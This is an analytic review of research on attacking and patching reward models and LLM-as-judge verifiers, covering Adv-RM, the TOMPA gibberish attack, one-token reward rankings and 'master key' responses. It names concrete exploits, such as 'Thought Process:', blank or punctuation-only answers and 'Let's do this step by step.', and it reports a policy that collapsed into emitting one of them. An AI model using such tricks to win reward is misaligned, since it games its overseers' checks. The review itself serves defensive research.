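Call the target's score R1 and the second critic's score R2, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An obvious goal for the attacker is to make the two scores differ as much as possible while keeping R1 above a threshold T, the average R1 of an ordinary policy's responses to the same prompt. But two critics can also disagree about how good a good response is. Scores of 4 and 1 differ by as much as scores of 1 and −2, and only the second case looks like an error. Bukharin and colleagues therefore give R2 a larger weight, λ:

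reward = R1 − λR2, if R1 > T
reward = R1 − C, otherwise

They tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for λ. With λ = 10, scores of R1 = 1 and R2 = −2 give a reward of 1 + 20 = 21, while scores of 4 and 1 give −6. A one-point drop in R2 raises the reward ten times as much as a one-point rise in R1, so once a response clears the threshold, the attacker increases its reward mainly by lowering R2.

The constant C is meant to give responses below the threshold a lower reward than those above it. The paper's appendix sets C = −25, which does not fit the printed formula. A response with R1 = −1 would get −1 + 25 = 24, more than the successful attack above, and the attacker would learn to write responses that the target scores low. The code presumably subtracts 25, giving this response −26, since the training curve shows R1 rising and R2 falling. Even then, with λ = 10 and a threshold near zero, a response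 that barely clears the threshold gets less than one that barely misses it if the first response's R2 is above about 2.5, though such scores should be rare.

The attacker starts as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and learns with RLOO, an algorithm that samples several responses to each prompt (four here) and compares the reward of each with the average of the others. The reward formula, as printed, has no KL penalty, so the attacker can drift far from normal writing. It still starts from normal writing, unlike the attacks in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026), which are outside natural language.

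The researchers collect responses throughout the attacker's training and keep those that meet two conditions. R1 must exceed the threshold, and R1 − λR2 must have a z-score above 1.96, where the z-score is the number of standard deviations above the average for ordinary responses. If the values followed a normal distribution, about 2.5% of ordinary responses would meet the second condition. Suppose R1 and R2 have a correlation of 0.8 on ordinary responses. R1 − 10R2 then has a standard deviation of √(1 + 100 − 16), or 9.2, so the response that earned 21 has a z-score of 2.3 and the researchers keep it.

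### Disagreement in place of a label

No person or stronger model confirms that the collected responses are bad. To test whether disagreement can replace that check, Bukharin and colleagues used a simulation like that of Gao and colleagues. Their gold model was Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, an NVIDIA critic with 70 billion parameters. They used it to relabel a public preference dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, then trained two 8-billion-parameter critics on the new labels with different random seeds.

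The correlation between disagreement and gold score was −0.05 on responses from an ordinary policy and −0.70 on the attacker's responses, although R1 was similar in both sets. A linear fit on disagreement would explain 0.25% of the variance in gold score in the ordinary set and about half in the attacker's set.

A likely reason is that small differences between two similar reward models are mostly noise from training, while large ones appear where the training data no longer constrain either model. Bukharin and colleagues conclude that disagreement is useful for finding failures, but that penalising it throughout policy training, as some ensemble methods do, may just add noise. Their figure for ordinary responses agrees with work by Gleave and Irving (2022). *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) reports that Gleave and Irving found that picking examples to label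 by ensemble disagreement was no better than picking them at random.

The −0.70 correlation depends on this particular setup, in which the attacker selected its responses for a low R2 and the second critic was trained on the gold model's labels. With R1 roughly constant, more disagreement means a lower R2, so the correlation largely reflects how well the second critic identifies the attacker's bad responses. It would be weaker if the second critic had learned something different from what the gold model measures.

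### Attacks on three leading reward models

In the simulation, an attack succeeded under the strict criterion if the target scored the response above average and the gold model scored it more than 1.96 standard deviations below average. For each prompt, the researchers generated four attacks and kept the one with the largest weighted gap. These attacks succeeded on 93% of training prompts and 100% of test prompts. TextFooler, an older attack that replaces words with synonyms, never met the criterion.

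A policy trained against the target in the normal way, for three times as many steps as gave the best results, is a more informative comparison. It met the strict criterion on only 3% of training prompts and 1% of test prompts, and its responses were often good but had quirks such as too much formatting. The attacker evidently finds much worse responses than ordinary training of this length does, so a patch could remove errors that an ordinary policy would rarely have reached.

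Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three public reward models that were among the best on RewardBench at the time. Here, an attack succeeded if the target scored the attacker's response higher than another response but the reference judge preferred the other one. Four people judged 50 samples per method without knowing which method had produced each response. Two language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 405B, judged attacks on 128 prompts, and a verdict counted only if it stayed the same when the order of the two responses was swapped.

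| Target | Second critic | Success by human judgement | By DeepSeek-R1 | By Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | an in-house model | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% |

Human judges found that TextFooler and prolonged ordinary training succeeded only 13–24% of the time. The human figures are approximate because they are based on 50 samples. A method with a true success rate of 94% would still succeed on all 50 about one time in twenty, and the standard errors for TextFooler and prolonged ordinary training are 5 to 6 percentage points.

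Each target had its own weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt, the 70B model to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the 340B model to responses without punctuation. Attacks on one NVIDIA model did not work on the other, and transfer involving the Skywork model was weak. The search itself favours this result, so it may not mean that reward models have few errors in common. The attacker targeting the 340B model was rewarded for writing responses that the 70B model scored very low, so its attacks were unlikely to fool the 70B model too.

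For the 70B model, people confirmed 83% of the attacks, but Llama 405B confirmed only 24%. Someone relying on Llama 405B alone would have concluded that the model resisted about three attacks in four. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the attacks may fool language-model judges too. Llama 405B belongs to the same model family as the 70B critic, and Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that models with the same developer or base architecture tend to make more of the same errors. But gibberish buried in a long text may just be easy to miss, and requiring the same verdict in both orders makes the count stricter.

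In the simulation, the researchers also removed parts of the method. The strict success rate on training prompts fell from 93% to 73% without the filter, to 16% without the unequal weights and to zero without the threshold. The last result makes sense because an attacker without a threshold can get a high reward by writing something so bad that both critics reject it. The result for equal weights suggests that most of the disagreement an attacker finds by maximising R1 − R2 is not about terrible responses.

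### Retraining on the attacker's responses

In each pair in the patch, the rejected response comes from an attacker and the chosen response comes from an ordinary policy given the same prompt. To avoid poor chosen responses, the researchers use only those that the target scores above the ordinary policy's average. They add about 1,000 pairs to the original preference data and train a new critic from scratch. Then they train a new attacker against the new critic, add what it finds and retrain. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeds.

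That is a new attack on the patched critic, which the 2025 REFORM paper does not report. It's good evidence that the patched critic did more than memorise 1,000 examples, because the second attacker could look for new weaknesses. However, it tests only one kind of search. An attack of this kind can fail because the target no longer makes gross errors, or because the second critic no longer gives low scores to the text the target gets wrong. If both critics were trained on the same failure examples, they would also agree more on such text, leaving the attacker less disagreement to exploit.

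The labels depend on the argument that responses far from the training distribution are probably bad, because they differ from what expert writers produce. People did not confirm 17% of the attacks on the 70B model and 21% of those on the 340B model, counting ties as unconfirmed. If a similar share of the patch data were unconfirmed, around 200 of the 1,000 pairs would teach the critic nothing useful or the wrong thing. The simulation suggests a smaller share, since 93% of its attacks on training prompts passed a much stricter test.

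The attacker's response is also the rejected one in every Adv-RM pair, whereas REFORM put its strange texts on both sides of the comparison. A critic can therefore fit the new pairs by learning to recognise the attacker's style and scoring it low. This would stop the same attacker, but could also penalise good responses that look unusual. The patch can only correct scores that are too high, and the paper has no test for new false negatives of this kind.

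In the simulation, policies did best when the critic had trained on about 1,000 of the attacker's responses, and worse when it had trained on more. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the responses are too similar to one another, so the critic overfits to them. Reinforcement learning often produces similar responses because it concentrates on whatever earns the most reward. The similarity is also consistent with the single dominant weakness that Bukharin and colleagues describe for each large model. A second round helped because a new attacker had to find a different weakness, but further rounds brought little gain.

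### Effects on policy training

The researchers tested the patch on 8-billion-parameter critics, not on the three large models they had attacked. In the simulation, they trained policies with RLOO against the patched critic and tracked the gold score. The patch raised the highest gold score only slightly. The main difference came later in training, when the gold score declined under the ordinary critic but mostly held up under the patched one. Responses also lengthened less with the patch.

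The patch therefore reduces the harm from training for too long, but does little for a developer who already knows when to stop. In practice nobody has a gold score to watch, so the wider margin for error is valuable. The result also fits the earlier observation that ordinary training seldom reaches the attacker's worst responses. One would expect a patch against such responses to matter most late in training, when the policy has moved furthest from where it started.

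With critics trained on the original labels in HelpSteer2-Preference, the policy stayed better than its starting model for two to three times as many steps as with a conventional critic. RRM, the data augmentation method that also served as a baseline for REFORM, did well but was less stable. Llama 405B, DeepSeek-R1 and the 70B NVIDIA critic judged the policies. Earlier in the same paper, the attacker had fooled the 70B critic, and Llama 405B had failed to confirm most of those attacks, so a policy that had learned similar tricks might look better to these two judges than it was. The paper reports no human evaluation of the trained policies, so the best support comes from DeepSeek-R1, which had agreed more closely with people.

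Accuracy on ordinary comparisons, as measured by RewardBench, rose from 83.29 to 83.99, with gains on difficult chat pairs (61.2 to 64.0) and reasoning (89.4 to 90.7) and small losses on easier chat and safety. However, the researchers had used RewardBench scores to choose which checkpoint of each critic to keep, so the test was not independent. The scores rule out a large loss of accuracy but do not establish a gain.

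Two rounds of Adv-RM roughly triple the computing time. Training an 8-billion-parameter critic takes 32 hours on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, and training a policy takes 192, for a total of 224. Each round adds 192 hours for the attacker and 32 for the new critic, which brings the total to 672 after two rounds. This total excludes the second critic, which would add at least 32 hours if it also had to be trained.

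### Errors that both critics share

Adv-RM can miss responses that both reward models overrate, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. This is its most serious limitation, and the problem was known long before. In another item of their 2016 list, Amodei and colleagues proposed combining several reward functions to make them harder to exploit, but added that some bad behaviour might still score well on all of them.

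The weighted reward makes this worse than a simple blind spot. Suppose a response has true quality q, both critics overrate it by the same amount c, and each also makes an error of its own, u1 or u2. The scores are then R1 = q + c + u1 and R2 = q + c + u2, and with λ = 10 the attacker's reward is

R1 − 10R2 = −9(q + c) + u1 − 10u2.

The attacker loses 9 points for every point by which both critics overrate a response, so it learns to avoid such responses. It also gains 10 points for every point by which the second critic underrates a response, so some of the failures it finds may be good responses. Three invented cases with a threshold of zero illustrate this.

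| Error | True quality | R1 | R2 | Attacker's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target overrates a bad response | −2 | 1 | −2 | 21 |
| The second critic underrates a good response | 1 | 1 | −2 | 21 |
| Both overrate a bad response | −2 | 1 | 1 | −9 |

The top two rows look the same from the scores alone. In the bottom row, a serious error gives the attacker a negative reward, and the filter would discard it. Afrin and Shihab prove the first point for any number of critics. Raising a response's true quality by some amount and lowering every critic's error by the same amount leaves all the scores unchanged. Therefore, no calculation on the scores can distinguish a good response from one that all the critics overrate. Distinguishing them requires outside evidence, such as a human label or a checkable answer, or an assumption about how the errors arise.

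How much this matters depends on how many errors real critics share. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues studied ensembles, which combine the scores of several critics, for example by averaging. They trained five T5 language models from scratch with different random seeds, then trained each on preferences five times, again with different seeds, to produce 25 critics. All 25 had similar accuracy on ordinary test pairs. But critics from different starting models often disagreed about which of 16 responses was best, and on two of the three tasks they disagreed more than half the time. Critics from the same starting model agreed more and gave overly high scores to the responses the others ranked first.

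Averaging the scores of five reward models helped, especially when they were trained from different starting models. On a summarisation task with best-of-N sampling, responses chosen by such an ensemble beat those of the starting policy 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble that shared a starting model and 85.3% for a single reward model. Yet Eisenstein and colleagues found five forms of reward hacking that even the more varied ensembles did not prevent. Policies trained to be helpful began to write lists in about half of their answers, although only 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the data were lists. Summaries doubled in length and copied more from the source. When the reward models rewarded factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

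Their explanation is that ensembles express uncertainty well for borderline cases but understate it for inputs far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. Adv-RM looks for failures on those distant inputs. In its simulation, the two critics also had the same starting model and differed only by random seed, which was the less varied kind of pair in Eisenstein's study. The attacker still found many errors, so a little variety is enough to expose some of them, but it may have missed a large share.

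A patch may reduce an error that the reward models share, even if the search didn't single it out. Every member of Eisenstein's ensembles encouraged longer responses, a form of reward hacking, yet policies trained against the patched critic in the Adv-RM simulation showed little growth in length. Perhaps this is because many of the attacker's rejected responses were long, but the paper doesn't test this explanation.

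### Choosing a second critic

More recent measurements suggest that it is hard to find a second judge whose errors are independent of the first's. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked language models to choose the better of two responses. They built ten judges from five small open models with two prompts each, and found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of two judges. By a standard formula, n judges whose errors have correlation ρ give as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges, which is about 3.5 for these ten.

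Stronger judges made more similar errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were 91–93% accurate, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Strong judges from different providers shared about as many errors as those from the same provider, although Kim and colleagues found that having a common developer made models' errors more alike. Both studies report that accurate models tend to make similar errors.

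The correlation between a strong judge and a weak one was only 0.07. A weaker model may therefore be better for exposing a strong critic's errors, but the weak judges were right only about two-thirds of the time. Adv-RM gives R2 a tenfold weight, so an inaccurate second critic would lead the attacker to many good responses that this critic underrates. The correlation and accuracy figures come from language models prompted to compare two responses, and the correlations may differ for reward models that output a score.

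Adding more evaluators doesn't solve the problem either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment on school mathematics that trained a policy on the combined verdicts of several evaluators. The reward was smoother than with one evaluator, but the policy's accuracy improved at first, then declined while its reward kept rising, as before.

In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) measured how closely disagreement tracks error in a search of this type. They trained five models to predict which of two responses a language-model judge would prefer. The models' average prediction was wrong on 24% of unseen pairs. The error rate was 41% on the tenth of pairs where the models disagreed most and 8% where they agreed most closely. A search for disagreement would miss the errors in that last group.

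Formenti and colleagues then trained two policies against each other. A leader writes a response, and a follower reads it and writes an alternative that makes the five models disagree about which is better. The leader learns to write responses that make this hard. This is meant to stop the follower from relying on tricks that work against only one style of response, a problem similar to the lack of variety in Adv-RM's data. When they kept the leader fixed, the follower became worse at following instructions.

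Training the policies roughly doubled the share of pairs that were errors with high disagreement, from 4.4% to 9.6%. Disagreement counts as high here if it reached a level that only a tenth of the untrained policies' pairs did. The untrained policies produced more errors in total, 34% of pairs against 19%, but only about one in eight of those errors had high disagreement, so disagreement would not flag most of them. Some of the unflagged errors may be near-ties, which this count includes.

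About 30% of the high-disagreement pairs that the trained policies produced were errors. This is far below Adv-RM's success rates, partly because the two papers measure different things. Adv-RM looks for terrible responses that one particular critic overrates, whereas Formenti and colleagues count errors in the average prediction of all five models, which is harder to fool. Because that average already ranked about 70% of the pairs correctly, disagreement could not serve as an automatic label here. Formenti and colleagues propose collecting new labels for such pairs before retraining, but have not yet tested whether the retrained models would be more robust.

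## Searching outside ordinary language

The attackers in REFORM and Adv-RM start from language models that write normal text, so most of what they find is still recognisable as an attempt at an answer. But a reward model will score any sequence of tokens, and almost all possible sequences are gibberish unlike anything in its training pairs. In *Beyond Semantic Manipulation*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) searched this much larger space with a method called TOMPA (Token Mapping Perturbation Attack) to see whether a reward model can score gibberish above a good answer.

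### An attacker with remapped tokens

A language model handles text as a list of numbers, each standing for a token in its vocabulary. Models from different developers usually number their tokens differently, so software normally converts a policy's output to text and then to the critic's numbers. TOMPA skips this conversion and instead uses a fixed mapping from each of the attacker's tokens to an unrelated token in the critic's vocabulary. A sensible sentence from the attacker therefore reaches the critic as gibberish.

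The attacker then uses reinforcement learning to find gibberish that scores well. Its algorithm, GRPO, works much like Adv-RM's RLOO, but with groups of eight responses to a prompt instead of four. GRPO learns only from differences in score within a group, so the attacker can improve even when all eight responses score badly. The attacker needs only the critic's score, whereas Adv-RM also needs a second critic.

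Zhang and colleagues trained attackers on 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Training went through these prompts ten times, with eight responses to each prompt every time, for about 800,000 scored responses of up to 2,048 tokens. They tested the attackers on 100 prompts from another dataset, with eight responses to each. These prompts asked for random choices, facts, creative writing and opinions. An attack succeeded if the critic scored it above GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

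The labels here are more reliable than in REFORM or Adv-RM, because it doesn't take a second critic or a panel of judges to establish that an answer from GPT-5 is better than a long string of gibberish.

### Scores far above those of good answers

The attacks targeted Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which come from the same developer but are based on different language models. The table compares the attacks with GPT-5's answers and with sequences of 2,048 tokens drawn uniformly at random.

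| Critic | Responses | Mean score | Share scoring above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | GPT-5 answers | 17.48 | – |
| | Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| | TOMPA | 33.64 | 98% |
| Qwen | GPT-5 answers | 8.12 | – |
| | Random tokens | −7.94 | 1% |
| | TOMPA | 16.86 | 98% |

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 16 points translates to predicted odds of about 10 million to one that people will prefer the gibberish. For the Qwen critic, the average lead of 8.7 points translates to odds of about 6,000 to one. A developer could not catch these errors by setting aside the comparisons in which the critic's scores are close.

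The random sequences rule out two simple explanations for the attacks' high scores. If critics gave high scores to any unfamiliar input, random sequences would score well too, but none of the 800 beat GPT-5 on the Llama critic. Length alone doesn't explain the high scores either, since the random sequences were as long as the longest attack allowed. The scores of random sequences also varied little. The best of eight scored −2.33 on average, almost 20 points below GPT-5's answers, so drawing more random sequences would be very unlikely to reveal this flaw.

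The random-token control is less informative about repetition, because the successful attacks repeat a small set of fragments and uniformly random tokens almost never do. Random fragments repeated to the same length would have been a closer comparison. The attackers' progress does show that the pattern took some searching to find. On the Llama critic, their average score started at about −17, below that of random tokens, and increased slowly for about 500 training steps before it rose sharply.

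The scores also depend strongly on length. When Zhang and colleagues truncated the attacks, both critics gave low or negative scores to versions under 1,024 tokens. The Llama critic gave about 7 points to the first 1,792 tokens and more than 30 to the full 2,048. Removing the last eighth of a repetitive text hardly changes its content, so the content can't easily explain this jump. The attacker was trained with a limit of 2,048 tokens and may have learned a pattern that works only near that length. A shorter limit would block these sequences, but a new attacker trained under that limit might find others.

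This length effect also limits what we can conclude from an earlier search. Kwa and colleagues looked for high-scoring strings of 133 tokens and found only a small gain over normal text. They tested a different critic, and their strings were too short to reveal a flaw that appears only in texts more than ten times as long.

### Scoring every possible one-token answer

Very short responses don't need a search algorithm. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contain about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma. This produces a complete ranking, so no optimiser could find a higher-scoring single-token answer.

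The rankings differed even between models from the same developer. One put "love" and "wonder" near the top and slurs and words for violence at the bottom. Another scored "freedom" highly and gave its lowest scores mostly to fragments of computer code. Both ranked some ordinary words for minority groups among the worst answers. Christian and colleagues suspect that such words occur mostly in the rejected responses in safety training data, and that the models therefore learned to penalise the words themselves.

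To compare the models with people, they used a website where visitors choose which of two Wikipedia topics they rank higher. It had collected 1.8 million choices about some 7,500 topics. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between a model and the visitors averaged 0.29, so a model and the visitors put about 65% of pairs in the same order. Two models agreed on about 78% of pairs. The visitors ranked "Black people" around 200th, while the models' average rank for it was 6,591st. Some disagreement is expected because the visitors are not a representative sample and also saw pictures, but those differences are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 6,000 places.

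These errors are less striking than TOMPA's, but a policy is much more likely to run into them. A KL penalty discourages gibberish, but it does little to stop a policy from avoiding the names of certain groups, since many normal responses leave them out.

The same goes for another bias in the study, a preference for common words. After Christian and colleagues controlled for how positive or negative each word is, more frequent words still scored significantly higher in five of the ten models, and in eight when the question asked for the worst thing ever. A policy is likely to write common words anyway. Christian and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unknown how these biases interact with a KL penalty during training.

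Exhaustive scoring is practical only for very short answers, because the number of possibilities grows from 128,000 for one token to 16 billion for two, and has more than 10,000 digits for 2,048 tokens. One-token scores are also a poor guide to how high slightly longer answers can score. For one small model, the best single token scored 4.6. Christian and colleagues used a gradient-based search, which needs access to the model's internals, and found a three-token answer to the same question that scored 9.4. That answer was the word "LIFE" in capitals with some punctuation and formatting marks. Longer searches often produced ungrammatical strings.

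### First place on RewardBench 2

TOMPA's Llama target ranked first on *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a leading test of reward models, with an average score of 84.1. The Qwen model ranked sixth with 78.4. The test has 1,865 prompts and is harder than the original RewardBench. For most prompts, a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so random guessing would score 25%.

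The ranking is now slightly out of date. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports a higher score for a system that combines a language-model judge with rubrics and automatic checks. In the *Skill-RM* (2026) comparison, however, the Llama critic still leads the conventional reward models, which output a single learned score.

Its training data were also unusually extensive. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that the developers used 26 million preference pairs, selected jointly by people and language models, and that the resulting models resist biases towards style. That may well be true despite TOMPA's result, because TOMPA's sequences have no style in the usual sense. But the result shows that training a reward model on a huge, carefully filtered set of readable responses can leave its scores for unreadable ones almost unconstrained.

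RewardBench 2 could not have revealed this flaw. A critic could score 100% on it and still prefer TOMPA's output to every correct answer in it, because the benchmark's wrong answers come from people and from 20 language models. The category nearest to gibberish tests whether a critic can spot responses that don't address the prompt, and the Llama critic scored 98.4% on it. Those wrong answers are still fluent, because Malik and colleagues had a language model write them in answer to a slightly altered prompt.

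Under light optimisation, the benchmark does predict how well a reward model performs. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses from the same policy, on tasks such as mathematics, coding and factual questions. The correlation between benchmark score and performance on these tasks was 0.87. All the responses came from an ordinary policy, as in the benchmark itself, so the experiment did not test how the reward models score gibberish.

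The link was much weaker for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained policies against 17 reward models. Among those whose starting model and training data suited the policy, reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced about equally good results. Some reward models with top scores barely improved the policy because they had been built on a different starting model from the policy's. Malik and colleagues conclude that high accuracy is necessary for good training but not sufficient. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a similar problem with the older RewardBench, where higher scores among the best models went with worse results after training.

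TOMPA attacked only two reward models, both from the same series, and succeeded almost completely against both, so it does not show that better-ranked reward models are easier to fool. The larger score lead on the Llama model means little, because different reward models use different scales.

### Could ordinary training get there?

The attack makes gibberish easier to reach than normal training does. The training objective that Zhang and colleagues give includes a KL penalty, but it compares the attacker's own tokens, before the remapping, with what its starting model would write. The attacker therefore gets no extra penalty when the remapped sequence that reaches the critic is gibberish. In ordinary training, the penalty applies to the same text that the critic reads. Replacing GPT-5's answers with TOMPA's sequences would gain 16.2 points on the Llama critic. At the penalty weight Malik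 and colleagues used, β = 0.05, that gain would offset 323 nats of KL divergence, or 0.16 nats per token over 2,048 tokens. By this rough calculation, the starting model would have to give each token a probability of about 85% for the gain to offset the penalty.

Gibberish normally falls far short of this. The string that Kwa and colleagues found came to about 10 nats per token. At that rate, a sequence of 2,048 tokens would incur a penalty of more than 1,000 points for a gain of 16. The exact figures depend on the scale of the critic, but a gap this large leaves plenty of room for error.

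However, the KL penalty on repetitive gibberish may be much smaller than this estimate. Once a text has repeated the same fragment many times, a language model usually assigns high probability to further repetition. Suppose the first 50 tokens add 10 nats each to the KL divergence and the remaining 1,998 add 0.02 nats each. The total is 540 nats, which gives a penalty of 27 points with β = 0.05. With β = 0.0325, a lower value that Malik and colleagues also tried, the penalty is 17.5 points, only slightly more than the gain. These per-token figures are invented, and nobody has published the real ones for TOMPA's sequences. Still, a KL penalty might not rule out repetitive gibberish by the enormous margin that applies to random tokens.

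A policy would also have to find such a sequence, and the remapping made this much easier for TOMPA's attacker. An ordinary policy starts with readable answers that already score fairly well, and its first steps towards gibberish would lower its score. The length effect makes this worse, since a repetitive sequence that stops too early scores lower than a good answer. The remapping turned everything TOMPA's attacker wrote into gibberish from the beginning, so it could move to slightly higher-scoring gibberish without first giving up good answers.

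Normal conversion to text may also hinder these attacks. The attacks on the Llama critic consist largely of reserved tokens, which are set aside for special purposes and do not appear in normal writing. Some of these may be lost or changed when tokens are converted to text and back. Malik and colleagues avoided this problem by training only with critics that used the same tokeniser as the policy. A developer who mistakenly passed token numbers between models with different tokenisers would recreate the conditions of the attack and see the reward rise while the policy's text became meaningless.

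So TOMPA is strong evidence about the reward model but only weak evidence about what a policy will do in ordinary training. It matters more where no KL penalty constrains the text being scored. For example, Malik and colleagues mention that developers also use reward models to filter training data, and documents in such a dataset need not resemble a language model's output. Even there, an attack would have to work as plain text.

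Zhang and colleagues propose adversarial training as a defence but leave it to future work. Labelling the data would be easy, because any sequence of this kind can go into a preference pair as the rejected response. Getting enough variety would be harder. Adv-RM's patch stopped helping when it included too many similar attacks, and TOMPA's output is even more repetitive. A critic trained on that output might learn only to give low scores to a few fragments or reserved tokens. Checking whether it had learned more than that would require training a new attacker against the patched critic, preferably with a different remapping and length limit.

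## Errors of critics that grade mathematical reasoning

Many mathematics problems come with a reference solution, which is a firmer basis for labels than human preference. A verifier compares the final answer of a response with the reference answer and gives a reward of 1 if it judges that they match and 0 if not. A process reward model judges every step of a solution, so it can reject a bad argument that happens to end in the right answer. Researchers have found and patched errors in both kinds of critic. The reference solution makes labels easy to obtain in both cases, but the labels are much more reliable for final answers than for steps.

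### Why language models became verifiers

The simplest verifier is a program that compares two answers by fixed rules. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three such programs on solutions to problems from four datasets. They used GPT-4o's judgments as the correct labels, after finding that it agreed closely with people on 1,000 examples. More than 99% of the answers each program accepted were right. But the programs rejected about 14% of the right answers, because fixed rules often fail to match equivalent forms such as "3 hours" and "180 minutes". The programs did worse on answers from stronger models, which solve problems that have more complicated answers.

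These false negatives limit training. Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with a rule-based verifier and then with a hybrid, in which a small language model rechecks every answer that the rules reject. The policy's best average score on six mathematics tests was 55.0 with the rules and 57.3 with the hybrid. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) likewise reports that a strong language-model verifier matters more as answers become harder to check.

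However, the hybrid does not protect against false positives by the language model, because it passes meaningless answers to that model after the rules reject them.

### Full marks for "Thought process:"

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered from a failed training run how serious such false positives can be. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the verifier. The policy's responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and its KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply. When the researchers gave the policy 5,000 new questions, 94% of its responses consisted only of the words "Thought Process:". Most of the others were similar openings with no solution after them. The verifier accepted about 90% of these responses.

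The policy would have had to solve over 90% of the questions to earn more reward than it got from this error. The KL penalty also did little to discourage the error, because the response is so short. If the starting model would write only these words once in a million responses, always writing them adds 13.8 nats of divergence. At the penalty weight used here (0.01), that subtracts about 0.14 from the reward of 1 for each accepted answer. The long gibberish that TOMPA found would usually incur a far larger penalty.

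Zhao and colleagues tested ten near-empty responses, which they call "master keys", on a range of verifiers, using five sets of questions. Four were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and the others were phrases such as "Solution" in several languages. None contains an answer, so every acceptance is a false positive and nobody has to judge individual cases.

| Verifier | Average false-positive rate | Highest rate for one response on one dataset |
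|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B-Instruct | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |

Omni-Judge and General-Verifier are models trained specifically to check answers. On the MATH dataset of competition problems, General-Verifier accepted a blank space 67% of the time and a full stop only 1% of the time. The average acceptance rate across such responses can mislead, because a policy needs to find only one that the verifier often accepts.

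Zhao and colleagues suspect that large models solve the problem themselves and compare the reference answer with their own, ignoring the response. Such a model would accept any response if the reference answer was correct. As a partial test, they removed the question from the verifier's prompt, leaving only the response and the reference answer. The false-positive rate of Qwen2.5-72B fell from 79% to 3% on MATH and from 88% to zero on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. On NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions from many fields, it fell only from 62% to 50%.

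The explanation is probably incomplete, because LLaMA3-70B accepted 89% of near-empty answers to problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult contest, and it could hardly have solved that many itself. It accepted fewer on school arithmetic. Having the verifier reason before its verdict and taking the majority of five verdicts didn't reliably help. This lowered the average acceptance rate for Qwen2.5-72B from 67% to 51% but raised it for Qwen2.5-7B from 13% to 40%.

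### A patch made of first sentences

To repair the error, Zhao and colleagues started from 160,000 graded responses that other researchers had used to train a verifier called Multi-sub RM. They picked 20,000 of the questions, had GPT-4o-mini write a solution to each, and kept only the first sentence. A typical one says only that the task is to find the mode, median and average of some students' donations. They labelled all 20,000 sentences as wrong answers and trained new verifiers, called Master-RMs, on the combined data.

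The label depends only on where the text was cut, so it would be wrong if the first sentence already gave the answer. This may happen with very easy questions but should be rare. The researchers made sure that none of the ten test responses appeared in the training data.

The 7-billion-parameter Master-RM accepted 0.1% of the near-empty responses on average, and at most 2.9% for any one response on any one dataset. It remained accurate on normal answers. Its agreement with human graders on 500 responses, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.90, compared with 0.91 for Multi-sub RM (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

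However, most of the improvement occurred without the patch. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model underlying both verifiers, had an average false-positive rate of 12.6%. Multi-sub RM, trained without the extra sentences, had a rate of 1.1%, although it used a different prompt. Almost all its remaining errors were on NaturalReasoning, where the patch reduced the rate from 5.2% to 0.7%. On the other four datasets, Multi-sub RM's average was 0.1% or lower, which left little room for improvement.

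Zhao and colleagues also searched for new triggers by comparing about 1.5 million short sentences and dictionary entries with the known ones, using a model that gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors. One new trigger, "Let's do this step by step.", fooled GPT-4o on 50% of the school arithmetic problems. The paper reports results for the new triggers only on GPT-4o, so it is unclear whether the patch would work against triggers found in a new search. It also reports no training run with a Master-RM as the verifier, which would have tested whether the patch prevents the collapse that prompted it.

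### New triggers for the repaired verifier

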